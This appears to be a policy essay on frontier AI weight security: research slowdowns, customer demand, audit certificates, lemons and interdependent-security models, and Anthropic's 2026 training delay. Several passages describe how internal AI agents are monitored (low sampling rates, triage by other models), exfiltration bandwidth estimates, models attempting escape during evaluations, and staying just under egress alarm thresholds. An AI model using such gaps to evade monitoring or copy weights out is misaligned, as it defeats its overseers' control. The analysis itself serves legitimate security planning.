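The effort needed to introduce a security measure may differ greatly from how much the measure slows research afterward. Engineers who block outgoing traffic by default have to find and allow every legitimate connection, and they will break some of their colleagues' programs along the way. After that, most researchers may not notice the rule. A ban on interactive coding might take much less time to introduce but would slow researchers down every day.

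Still, the episode weakens the claim that a frontier developer can never slow down for security. Anthropic took researchers off training and paused most new features during intense competition, though no law or known theft forced it to. The slowdown lasted a few months and was for a model that Anthropic already had and thought attackers would want.

### How much productivity developers have lost

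Estimates of the continuing loss of research speed are scarce and mostly qualitative. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that its new rules for reviewing code changes improved security "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". The rules required extra reviews for some changes, and Anthropic used Claude to help check routine ones. The statement covers only this part of the ASL-3 work, and Anthropic published no measurements to support it. At the time, 5.2% of the company's employees worked in security and related roles, but this staffing figure is little help in estimating how much slower everyone else became.

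OpenAI tightened its internal rules in 2025 after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model, according to press accounts that relay reporting by the *Financial Times*. *OpenAI thinks it's being watched* (Gülen, 2025) describes a policy of "information tenting", which restricted employees' access to sensitive algorithms and new products. OpenAI had used the policy while developing its o1 model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the restrictions slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One person said that "you either had everything or nothing", but that OpenAI later became better at giving people access to the specific things they needed.

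This is useful evidence that compartments cause friction and that a company can reduce some of it with practice. But it rests on a few people's impressions, with no estimate of the time lost. It also mainly concerns secrecy about algorithms and product plans, not access to weights. Two-party approval for weight files would not have kept an OpenAI researcher from discussing o1 with a colleague, as the compartments did.

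RAND's 2026 study makes broader but no more precise judgements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden at their first two security levels and noticeable constraints at the third, although they note that defence contractors and other regulated companies already work under similar constraints. At the fourth and fifth levels, they expect security to "fundamentally reshape" how an organisation operates. They drew on interviews and a workshop with 20 participants, only one of whom they list as an expert in AI research. Security specialists who know what a control requires may still misjudge how it affects an experiment.

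Some numbers are available from other fields, though for different kinds of restriction. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, the young technicians who ran the calculating machines were not at first told what their calculations were for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his talk *Los Alamos from Below* that they solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. But this is one man's memory from decades later, and the team had also learned to run several problems through the machines at once.

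The economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of restricted access more carefully in a 2013 study of the human genome. For up to two years, the company Celera controlled access to some genes that it had sequenced first, while other genes were free for anyone to study. Williams found that Celera's control reduced later research and product development on its genes by roughly 20–30%. This is much stronger evidence that access rules can slow science, but those researchers were outsiders who had to deal with a company that owned the data. An AI developer wants its own staff to succeed and can build tools to help them, so restricting access to weights could slow its research much less.

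Anthropic's prototype isolated environments may soon provide better evidence than any of this, but the October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* does not include the results. Publishing even a rough range would help other developers, who otherwise have to guess or repeat the experiment.

### Whether a slowdown would decide the race

The case against strict controls is that a small loss of speed can erase a developer's lead. If controls slow research by 10%, a year's work takes about 41 extra days. Suppose the developer is six months ahead of its closest rival and has a 10% chance each year of a theft that would wipe out the whole lead. The expected loss from theft is about 18 days a year. On these figures, even controls that stopped every theft would lose the developer more of its lead than they saved.

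The opposing view is that good tools can remove most of the slowdown. If the same controls slowed research by only 3%, research would lose about 11 days a year, and the controls would be worth having. A developer could keep the slowdown that small by having an approver on duty, providing analysis tools inside the protected network and automating most code review. Brundage hopes companies could share secure designs, which would also help because each would have fewer tools to invent.

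Both calculations leave out the fact that a stolen model does not give the thief the method for building the next one, so a theft would probably not erase the developer's whole lead. Accounting for this would make controls look less worthwhile. But the calculations also leave out the harm a stolen model could do to the public, which may be the best reason to protect it.

Tools work best for tasks that researchers repeat. If an interface offers the common ways to fine-tune a model, few of the researchers who use them will need the raw weights. But someone has to anticipate a task before building a tool for it, and new research often involves tasks that nobody anticipated. The slowdown would therefore be greatest for the most original work with the largest models, which is probably the work a leading developer least wants to delay.

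The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues generally agreed that strong security was needed and that it would be expensive. They disagreed about whether it was worth it for a particular organisation. Without measurements of the effect on research speed, an executive can reasonably decide for or against isolated networks. Speed is a weaker reason to leave out hardware keys, approved devices or a loose egress limit, because these barely affect the research cycle.

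### AI agents as internal users

AI agents now do much of the work inside a frontier developer, and controls designed for people do not always suit them. Hourly sign-ins are little burden to an agent, but thousands of agents can make far more requests than people can check. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that most of its employees let Claude Code change code and run simple commands without asking first. An AI monitor flagged about 10,000 of Claude Code's actions a week. Other models filtered out false alarms and wrote summaries, and a researcher read the summaries and only about 20 transcripts. If Anthropic required a person to approve each sensitive action, either the agents would spend much of their time waiting or the approvals would become a formality.

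Monitoring agents after they act barely slows research, but it may reveal a theft only once it has happened. It can also miss most of what agents do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes monitoring that covered some kinds of internal traffic completely but sampled others at 0.2% or 0.02%. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. Removing agents' standing access to the weights is safer, and it should not slow the many agents that only write ordinary code.

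Agents also make it harder to keep egress limits low. If 100,000 agents run on a protected model and each sends 100 tokens a second to machines outside the enclave, together they need 40 megabytes a second. A connection that fast could carry two terabytes of weights in about 14 hours, which would give the developer very little time to notice a theft. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's private reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, which could greatly reduce the traffic. Alternatively, the protected model could send out only a plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside could carry it out.

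Agents make strict security easier in other ways. They can check code and write the tests it must pass before it enters an enclave. They can also work in a sealed building without phones, video calls or trips home. The fourth level of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' scale forbids AI coding assistants that run on someone else's machines. This would be a serious loss for most software companies, but a frontier developer can run its own assistant inside the secure area. If agents eventually do most of the research, it will matter less that an isolated network is inconvenient for people, and the main drawback will be any computing power that sits idle while code waits for approval.

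Developers have to contain their agents whether or not anyone tries to steal the weights. After its models gained access to real computer systems during evaluations, Anthropic paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block escape attempts. Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against misbehaving models to overlap substantially with defences against state attackers. A developer that has already accepted delays to contain its agents would therefore slow its research less by using some of the same barriers against theft.

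## Why customers do not see or pay for weight security

Developers could more easily justify strong weight security if customers paid extra for it. Business customers ask detailed security questions, and developers spend money to satisfy them, but the questions are mostly about the customer's own data, such as who can read it, how long the developer keeps it and whether the developer trains on it.

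After a theft of weights, the customer's service still works, and the thief may never have touched the customer's documents. Most of the harm would fall on whoever the thief attacked with the stolen model. Anthropic's Jason Clinton described the risk similarly in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, saying the company worried less about losing valuable intellectual property than about powerful technology reaching people who would misuse it.

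### What buyers ask about

California requires state agencies to fill in a form whenever they buy or renew a generative AI product. For moderate- or high-risk products, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025) sets 20 mandatory safeguards. Agencies must encrypt confidential information, keep cloud data in the United States and opt out of letting the vendor train on it. The questions do not cover whether the vendor could stop someone from copying the model. The closest safeguard calls for "zero-trust" systems, which check every request, even those from inside the network. Such systems might protect weights as a side effect.

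Banks have a similar guide, the *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024) from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group for sharing security information. Staff from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Mastercard and other firms wrote it. The guide sorts its questions for vendors into seven categories, including one on data privacy, retention and deletion and another on information security. A bank could ask about weight theft under information security, but the guide does not name it as a risk.

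There is at least one counterexample. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, publishes 247 security objectives for AI and says its 13 controls for model security cover the protection of weights. Vendors can answer a matching questionnaire, which has 320 questions according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026).

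However, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) does not mention theft under any of the 13 controls. Two of the controls protect the weight files against tampering. One compares checksums, short codes that change if anyone alters the file, and the other uses digital signatures to prove where the file came from. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original unchanged, so its checksum still matches, and the stolen copy carries a valid signature. The guidelines tell customers to rely on the provider's certificates and audit reports for the security of the training process.

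A recent dispute suggests that customers care much more about their own data than about the security of model weights. Some have contracts under which Anthropic keeps none of their prompts, but the company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models so that it can detect misuse spread over many requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post by a cybersecurity blogger, predicts that heavily regulated customers will start leaving over this. It also reports that Anthropic cannot stop state attackers from stealing its weights, but does not suggest that any customer would leave for that reason. The prediction is only one blogger's guess, but it fits the questionnaires.

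### How far data security also protects weights

Customers who demand good data security also pay for some weight security without meaning to, because hardware keys, central monitoring and prompt software updates make both data and weights harder to steal. Anthropic's hardening effort in spring 2026 reduced standing access to both.

At higher security levels, fewer of the measures that protect weights also protect customer data. An egress limit of one megabyte a second would delay a theft of weights by weeks, but a 100-megabyte file of customer records would get out in under two minutes. A customer who cares only about those records has little reason to pay for the limit, or for two-party approval for access to weights. Confidential computing is an exception, because it can hide both the weights and the customer's prompts from whoever controls the machine.

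This may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have reached roughly SL3 but not SL4. Much of SL1 and SL2, and parts of SL3, would be worth having just to protect customer data. Above that, developers have to pay for more and more measures that customers have not asked for.

### What the common certificates examine

Anthropic lists its certificates, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, on a help page that begins with its commitment to the security of "our users' information". Anthropic also offers a configuration for customers who handle American medical records, which shows that a developer will build special protection when customers cannot buy the product without it.

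| Certificate | What the auditor examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether a company's stated controls worked over a period, usually several months | Whether those controls would stop a skilled attacker |
| ISO 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for finding and treating security risks | Which risks its managers decide to accept |
| ISO 42001 | Whether the company manages its AI work in an orderly way, with assigned duties and assessments of possible harm | How hard the weights are to steal |

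Suppose a company says that a second employee must approve every request for access to its weights. A SOC 2 auditor might pick 25 requests from the past six months and check that each has a second approval. If all 25 do, the control passes. This test would catch a company that had stopped following its own rule, but it would not detect a state attacker who exploits an unknown software flaw, because that attacker never files a request.

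ISO 27001 requires a company to assess its risks, but managers can accept a risk that they consider too expensive to reduce. A developer could list theft of its weights by a foreign intelligence service, record that it accepts the risk, and still earn the certificate. Companies also choose which parts of the business an audit covers. California warns its agencies that a vendor may claim SOC 2 compliance based on a certificate that belongs to its hosting provider.

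Anthropic's own reporting shows that the certificates are weak evidence of protection against state attackers. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to align its security programme broadly with all three standards and had added protections for weights. In the same appendix, it listed state attackers among those it could not yet stop.

Developers have long known that ordinary commercial security is not enough. Anthropic's early statement *Frontier Model Security* called for protection "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". The industry's public emphasis has since changed. In June 2026, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, testified to the US Congress. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), argued that new AI capabilities do not demand new security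 practices, and that established ones such as access controls and penetration testing remain important. It warned about distillation but did not mention theft of weights. His advice is sound for the lower RAND levels, but SL5 requires hardware that developers cannot yet buy.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the American economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His main example was used cars. Suppose each car is worth between $0 and $2,000 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Every car should then be sold.

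But buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will offer the same price for all of them. If they offer $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car for sale is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so $1,000 is too much. If buyers offer $750, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average falls to $375 for owners and about $563 for buyers. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car for sale is worth only ¾*p* to a buyer, so nobody trades.

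Similar reasoning applies to AI developers, although a developer can choose how secure to be and a car's owner cannot choose how good the car is. Suppose customers pay $100 a month for a model and would pay $10 more if they knew that a state could not steal its weights. Protecting the weights costs the developer $6 a month per customer. If customers could tell which developers were secure, a secure developer would charge $110 and keep $4 more per customer than an insecure rival.

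Now suppose customers cannot see which developer is secure, because both say they take security seriously and hold the same certificates. Customers who think each developer has an even chance of being secure will pay either of them $105. The secure developer keeps $99 after paying for protection, while the insecure one keeps $105, so the secure developer would earn more by dropping the protection. Once customers realise this, they stop paying the extra $5, and neither developer provides protection, even though customers would have paid more for it than it cost.

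### Why better information might not be enough

Akerlof's argument assumes that buyers want the hidden quality. If customers would pay only ten cents more for secure weights, no developer would spend $6 on protecting them, even if everyone could see the result.

Customers have good reasons to offer so little. Suppose a thief would use a stolen model to attack 10,000 businesses and cost each $100,000. If all 10,000 paid for better security, they could reduce the chance of theft by five percentage points, which would be worth $5,000 to each. But one business's share of the payment reduces the chance by only a ten-thousandth of that, which is worth 50 cents to it, so it would do better to let the others pay. A business would also suffer the same attack if the thief stole the model from a developer it had never bought from.

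A customer may never hear that a developer's weights were stolen, and the theft would not make the service worse. Buyers of used cars, by contrast, eventually discover the quality of what they bought, so a dealer who sells bad cars can lose its reputation. Akerlof noted that guarantees can reassure buyers, but a refund for stolen weights would be worth little to customers who had lost nothing. The developer may not know how secure it is either. Anthropic's biological filters, a different kind of safeguard, were off for eleven months, which showed that a developer can be unaware of gaps in its own protections.

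Lack of demand seems to be the bigger obstacle, as the way customers treat their own data suggests. They cannot directly see how a developer handles their documents, so they use questionnaires, audits and contract terms to check. They could have demanded similar evidence about weight security if they had wanted it. A trustworthy public rating would solve Akerlof's problem, but it would not make customers pay for a benefit that mostly goes to other people.

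### Why developers keep the details secret

A developer also has difficulty proving that its weights are secure, because the evidence can help a thief. An attacker who knows the transfer speed at which an egress limit triggers an alarm can copy data just below that speed, and one who knows which data centre has not yet installed a control can start there. A careful customer would most need to know the exceptions to a control, but those exceptions are more useful to an attacker than the control's name.

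Anthropic has become more secretive about its security controls. In its February 2026 report, it marked a redaction on only one of ten controls, two-party approval, and gave public safety as the reason. In the August report, it withheld caveats on six of the ten. Customers cannot tell from the report whether those caveats describe minor exceptions or serious gaps.

Developers may redact information for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which was mainly about its models' behaviour, also withheld commercially sensitive information where the company thought the public benefit did not justify disclosure. An outsider cannot easily judge that decision, since an embarrassing weakness could also be commercially sensitive. Developers can tell one another more in private. According to Meserole, the Forum's six members have agreed to share information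 about vulnerabilities and threats, but this does not help a customer compare the members.

A developer could publish a security level or an auditor's verdict and keep the details secret. METR has done something similar for a different risk, the danger that AI could automate research. Anthropic gave it non-public material, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) publicly concluded that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Attackers might use a low security rating to choose a target, but they would learn much less from it than from a list of gaps. The rater would need real access, and a developer could commission a rating without waiting for a law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August report, according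 to Mowshowitz.

### Governments as customers

Government and defence agencies are the main exception, because they buy AI models that run on classified systems. They can insist on protection that ordinary customers would not pay for. They also have more reason to care about weight security, since a rival state could use a stolen model against them.

The clearest example is Claude Gov, which Anthropic runs in Amazon's classified clouds. Anthropic trains these models further to refuse fewer legitimate requests. Users must work from approved networks, and in February 2026 Anthropic said it did not monitor how they used the models.

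This protects the weights in those clouds, but probably as a by-product. An agency needs a classified system because it wants to give the model classified documents, and it would need one even if the weights were public. Its main concern is still its own data, although that data needs far stronger protection than a bank's.

The protection of the classified clouds does not extend to the commercial copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the most capable Claude Gov in February. A thief could train a stolen commercial copy to refuse less, and so obtain much of what makes the government version different. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, was available only outside the classified clouds, so the strongest protection covered a weaker model.

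Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 0.1% from the classified cloud and 5% from the commercial ones. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is then about 5.1%. Making the classified cloud ten times safer would reduce this only to about 5.0%, while halving the risk in the commercial clouds would reduce it to about 2.6%. A government that wants to keep the model from a rival state would therefore gain much more from better commercial security than from making its own copy safer.

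A developer that has learned to run its model on an isolated network could use the same software in its own data centres, and staff with clearances could help design the defences there. But the sealed buildings and vetted operators belong to Amazon's classified business, and the developer would have to pay for their equivalents elsewhere. Unless an agency makes its purchase depend on the security of every copy of the model, the developer can satisfy its most demanding customer without better protecting its commercial copies.

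## Why the first developer to secure its weights gains little

If customers will not pay for weight security, a developer's main commercial reason to buy it is to prevent the theft of its own model. That protection is worth less when a rival keeps a similar model behind weaker defences, because a thief can steal the rival's model instead. The careful developer then has to compete with much the same stolen model as if it had done nothing.

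### The airline problem

Economists call this interdependent security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses the example of airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that does not. This happened in 1988 to Pan Am flight 103, which exploded over Lockerbie. The bomb started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it.

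The simplest version has two identical airlines. *L* is the loss from a bomb and *c* is the cost of screening. An airline that does not screen has a probability *p* of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane. If the other airline does not screen, a bomb may also arrive from that airline, with probability *q*. Screening removes the risk of loading a bomb directly but not the risk of receiving one from the other airline.

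Screening is worth the money when *c* < *pL* if the other airline screens, but only when *c* < *pL*(1 − *q*) if it does not. The second condition is stricter because an airline can lose a plane only once. With probability *q*, a bomb transferred from the other airline destroys the plane anyway, so screening saves nothing.

Kunreuther and Heal give an example with *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000 and *c* = 185. An airline whose partner screens can avoid an expected loss of 200 by spending 185, so it screens. If its partner does not screen, the same 185 avoids an expected loss of only 180, so it doesn't. Either both airlines screen or neither does, and neither can gain by changing alone. But both are better off if they both screen, since each then pays 185 instead of expecting to lose 280.

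Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a careful airline could refuse bags from careless ones, or that a trade association could require all its members to do so. AI developers lack this remedy, because refusing to deal with a careless rival would not protect them from the effects if that rival's model were stolen.

### Two developers with similar models

In an example with illustrative figures, two developers have similar models. Over a few years, a thief has a 0.6 probability of stealing the weights from a weakly protected developer and a 0.1 probability of stealing them from a strongly protected one. Success against one developer does not affect the chances against the other.

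The thief fails 40% of the time against a weak developer and 90% of the time against a strong one. If both developers are weak, the thief gets at least one model with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. If one upgrades, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64, and if both do, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The first upgrade therefore lowers this probability by 0.20 and the second by 0.45, although the two developers have done the same work. Each upgrade lowers one developer's own risk by 0.5, but this keeps the thief from getting a model only if the thief also fails against the other developer, which is more likely when the other developer is already strong.

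The first developer to secure its weights also slows its own research while its rival carries on. Suppose the theft of either model would cost each developer $10 billion, and strong protection costs a developer $3 billion, including the cost of the delay. Going first reduces a developer's expected losses by $2 billion, which is less than the protection costs. Going second reduces them by $4.5 billion. Each developer would therefore secure its weights only if the other had already done so. With neither model secured, each developer expects to lose $8.4 billion. If both were secured, each developer's total expected cost, including protection, would be $4.9 billion.

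Whether the developers upgrade depends on the price of protection. Below $2 billion, each would buy it whatever the other did. Between $2 billion and $4.5 billion, each would upgrade if it were confident that the other would too. Between $4.5 billion and $6.5 billion, both would still be better off if both upgraded, but each would do better by keeping its weak protection while the other upgraded. This last case is a prisoner's dilemma, which assurances alone would not solve because each developer would want to break its word.

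Nobody outside the companies knows which range applies to SL4. Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards is useful in the middle range, where a developer mainly needs to know that others will follow. But the promise can't get adoption started if every developer waits for another to go first.

The first developer to secure its weights gains less when there are more developers. With five similar developers, all with weak security, the thief steals at least one model about 99% of the time. The first developer to upgrade its security lowers this by 1.3 percentage points, while the fifth lowers it by 33. Kunreuther and Heal found the same pattern in computer networks, where a virus on one machine can infect all the others. As the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting one of them falls towards zero.

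*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), applies this reasoning to AI developers, who may be "disincentivized from investing in security" if they believe their peers are not investing. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measurement, and the study's 17 interviews were mostly about which controls were hard to build and where the government could help.

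### How thieves choose their targets

The two-developer example assumes that a thief tries to steal from both and that the two attempts are independent. The table shows how the thief's chance of getting a model changes under other assumptions.

| Thief | Both weak | One strong | Both strong | First upgrade removes | Second upgrade removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries both, with independent results | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
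| Tries both, and any method that beats one weak developer beats the other | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Has one attempt and picks the weaker target | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Has one attempt and cannot tell which is weaker | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Real thefts would probably not be independent. Developers rent from some of the same cloud companies and buy similar chips and software, so a thief with one good zero-day might be able to use it against several of them. In the extreme case, shown in the second row, the first upgrade achieves nothing because anyone who could have robbed the upgraded developer can still rob the other.

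The third row describes a situation like Kunreuther and Heal's example of a burglar who sees an alarm on one house and goes next door. When one developer upgrades its security, its own chance of theft falls from 0.30 to zero, but the other developer's rises from 0.30 to 0.60. Upgrading first therefore greatly benefits a developer that cares only about its own copy, but it doesn't benefit the public, because a theft is still just as likely.

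That requires thieves to see who is well protected. Weight security is mostly hidden, so the fourth row may be more realistic for an attacker with one attempt. In that row, the first upgrade is worth as much as the second, which removes the reason to wait. Hidden protection can also discourage thieves in general, but the buyer gets little of that benefit. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a concealed tracking device for cars, whose buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit to society.

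Leading states can make more than one attempt. If RAND is right that each can run more than 100 fourth-class operations a year, the first two rows describe them best. In those rows the first upgrade removes between zero and 0.20 of the risk, so the first developer to upgrade gains least against the attackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

### When one developer is clearly ahead

The result changes if one developer has a much better model. A thief who wants that model has to steal it from that developer, because a poorly protected rival's model is no longer a substitute. If theft of the better model would cost the leader $10 billion and theft of the rival's model would cost the leader nothing, strong protection lowers the leader's expected loss from $6 billion to $1 billion. The leader would pay $3 billion for that protection even if no other developer had secured its weights.

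Most leads are smaller. Let *V* be the leader's loss, in billions of dollars, if the thief gets only the rival's model. While the rival's protection stays weak, strong protection saves the leader 0.5 × (10 − 0.6*V*). The saving is $2 billion if the models are equally good (*V* = 10) and $5 billion if theft of the rival's model wouldn't harm the leader (*V* = 0). If strong protection costs $3 billion, the leader should go first when *V* is below about 6.7, which means that theft of the rival's model would cost the leader less than two-thirds as much as theft of its own.

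A leader that upgrades for its own reasons gives others a stronger reason to upgrade too. If a theft from either developer would cost the follower $10 billion, upgrading saves the follower $2 billion while the leader is unsecured and $4.5 billion once the leader is secure. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) extended their theory to unequal parties and worked out when one party's investment leads others to invest.

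Leads are short, and SL4 takes years to reach. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*), and by October the company said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched them at exploiting software flaws. A developer that orders a secure building because it is ahead may have lost its lead by the time the building is ready. The work can also use up the lead it is meant to protect. A leader therefore has good reason to adopt protection that works within months, and a weaker reason to adopt the slow measures.

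### Whether a first mover can bring others along

A good counter-argument is that the first developer to secure its weights makes protection easier for the others. It finds out which designs work, how much they slow research and what tools researchers need. A chipmaker that adds a security feature for one developer can also sell it to the others.

Suppose strong protection instead costs each of the two similar developers $5 billion. Neither would buy it, even if the other already had. But if the first developer's experience lowers the second's price to $4 billion, the second will upgrade, because doing so saves it $4.5 billion before the price is counted. The first pays the full $5 billion, but its total cost, including the remaining risk, falls from $8.4 billion to $6.9 billion, so it gains $1.5 billion by going first.

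If the rival does not follow, however, the first mover's total cost is $11.4 billion, $3 billion more than if it had done nothing. On these figures, going first makes sense only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to follow. The first mover also has to share what it learned, and sharing would not reduce some costs much, because each developer needs its own shielded rooms and vetted staff.

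Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more confident that other developers follow the first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push others to copy it. Technical safety work spreads because the company publishes it. Practices spread partly through recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. He also thinks the method works best for the leading company, which fits the theory, though his reason is different.

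This is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and he does not name the practices that spread through recruitment. The mechanism is plausible, but it probably works less well for weight security than elsewhere. A researcher may choose an employer for its safety research, but is less likely to choose one for its sealed rooms and ban on phones, which make the job less pleasant. Customers mostly ask about their own data. Publishing is also limited because the details of a defence can help an attacker. The media may be the best of these channels for weight security, because a newspaper can publish a security rating, as the *Financial Times* did in December.

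### Why safety frameworks and misuse classifiers spread

Other safety practices did spread among developers. By GovAI's count, eleven other companies followed Anthropic in adopting a safety framework. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both put automated filters against biological misuse on their strongest models. These filters, called misuse classifiers, check a user's request or the model's answer for dangerous content and can block it.

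The entries in this table are judgements based on how each practice works.

| Feature | Safety framework | Misuse classifier | SL4 security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see it? | Yes, anyone can read it | Partly, since users notice blocked requests | Hardly at all |
| Time needed | Short, because the developer has to write and approve a text | Moderate, because the developer can train and update software | Years for some parts |
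| Can the developer adjust it later? | Easily | Easily | With difficulty for buildings and chips |
| What can a rival copy? | Most of the text | The method | Designs, but not the finished facilities |
| Benefit if rivals do not copy it | Better reputation | Fewer attacks traceable to its own service | Small, unless the developer is ahead |

The last row explains more of the difference than interdependence does, because interdependence affects both kinds of protection. A user blocked by one company's classifier can try another company's model, just as a thief can try another developer. If someone used Claude to plan a biological attack, investigators might find the conversation on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic would have to explain why it had not blocked the conversation. A company can avoid that blame by blocking such requests, whatever its rivals do. If the attacker used a stolen copy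 instead, the developer would have no record of the conversation and might not know about the theft.

Being visible can also cost a developer sales. Constantin reports Amodei as saying that competitors sometimes promote their own products by pointing to how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks, and Amodei thinks it probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But in April, *Dario's weird race to the top* (Bau, 2026) praised Anthropic for pausing when there was so much money to be made, and judged that the race to the top was working so far. A developer that spent the same four months rebuilding its internal network would be unlikely to receive such praise.

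The first mover also may not have caused the others to follow. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that shared pressure from regulators could also explain why rival laboratories have similar safety frameworks. The history partly supports this. Anthropic supplied a framework to copy, but the government-organised Seoul summit gave the companies a reason to copy it at about the same time, so none had to worry much about acting alone.

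### A plan to start with three companies

An early plan for weight security relied on persuading companies one at a time. *Setting a High Standard for Frontier Model Security* (Costafreda-Fu, Peterson and Illies, 2023) proposed surveying the industry by 2025, then getting three or more companies to adopt advanced security practices by 2026 (or the end of 2025, according to one passage). The whole industry would then commit to a common set of practices by 2027, and governments would enforce them by 2030. The practices would come from fields such as nuclear security and include two-party control, insider-threat programmes and isolated networks.

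The plan predates RAND's 2024 report and did not aim for SL5. It called for three companies to adopt specific practices and check their own compliance, which is much easier. The hope was that the first adopters would change which practices the industry considered reasonable. Voluntary action was not expected to be enough in the long run, because a company could gain an advantage by spending less on security.

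RAND's report came close to the survey the plan called for, although there is no sign that the plan prompted it. The second step is harder to judge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly known to have adopted two-party control, the easy part of the plan. That is one company short of the target, but a third may have adopted it without saying so, since the plan allowed companies to verify themselves. No frontier developer is known to have put its main research or its commercial models on isolated networks, the part of the plan that would do most to stop a state. There is also no public evidence that any company adopted these practices because of the plan.

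### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

The best evidence that a developer might go first in securing its weights is a decision by Anthropic. In November 2026 it postponed the pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, which delayed the whole model because pre-training comes first. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. He said that no particular incident had prompted it (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

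The six-week delay was to training, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reports. Some news coverage confused it with two separate decisions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release.

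In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic had already told investors that it postponed pre-training by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also warned there that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors. A company can face legal claims over false statements in a prospectus, so this disclosure is better evidence than a blog post would be that weight security was a real reason for the delay.

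The delay also sets Anthropic back. If it were six months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be almost a quarter of its lead. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. Rojas reports that smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

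So a developer will sometimes invest in weight security before its rivals do. This fits the theory if Anthropic believes it has a lead worth protecting. But Amodei's explanation is about safety, and a company that cares about harm to the public will protect its weights more than its own losses justify. Neither motive has yet led a developer to reach SL4. Six weeks is enough time to remove unnecessary access, tighten egress limits and fix known weaknesses, but not to design a chip or construct a shielded building. Anthropic has not said which security level it wants to reach before training starts.

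Anthropic has decided not to use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days. That is shorter than the delay of at least 60 days that its CEO, Amodei, wants legislation to require of all developers. It is too early to know whether other developers will match Anthropic's delay. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, but a developer can support common rules without being willing to accept a similar delay alone.

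## Open-weight releases and distillation as reasons to discount weight security

Protecting a model's weights is worthwhile only while the model is better than what a thief could get elsewhere, and that may not be long. Some developers publish their weights. If one of them releases an equally good model within months, a closed developer that has spent billions on security has protected its lead for only those months. A rival may not need to wait, because it can send a closed model millions of questions, as a customer would, and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Shielded buildings and egress limits don't prevent this, since the answers leave through a service that the developer wants people to use.

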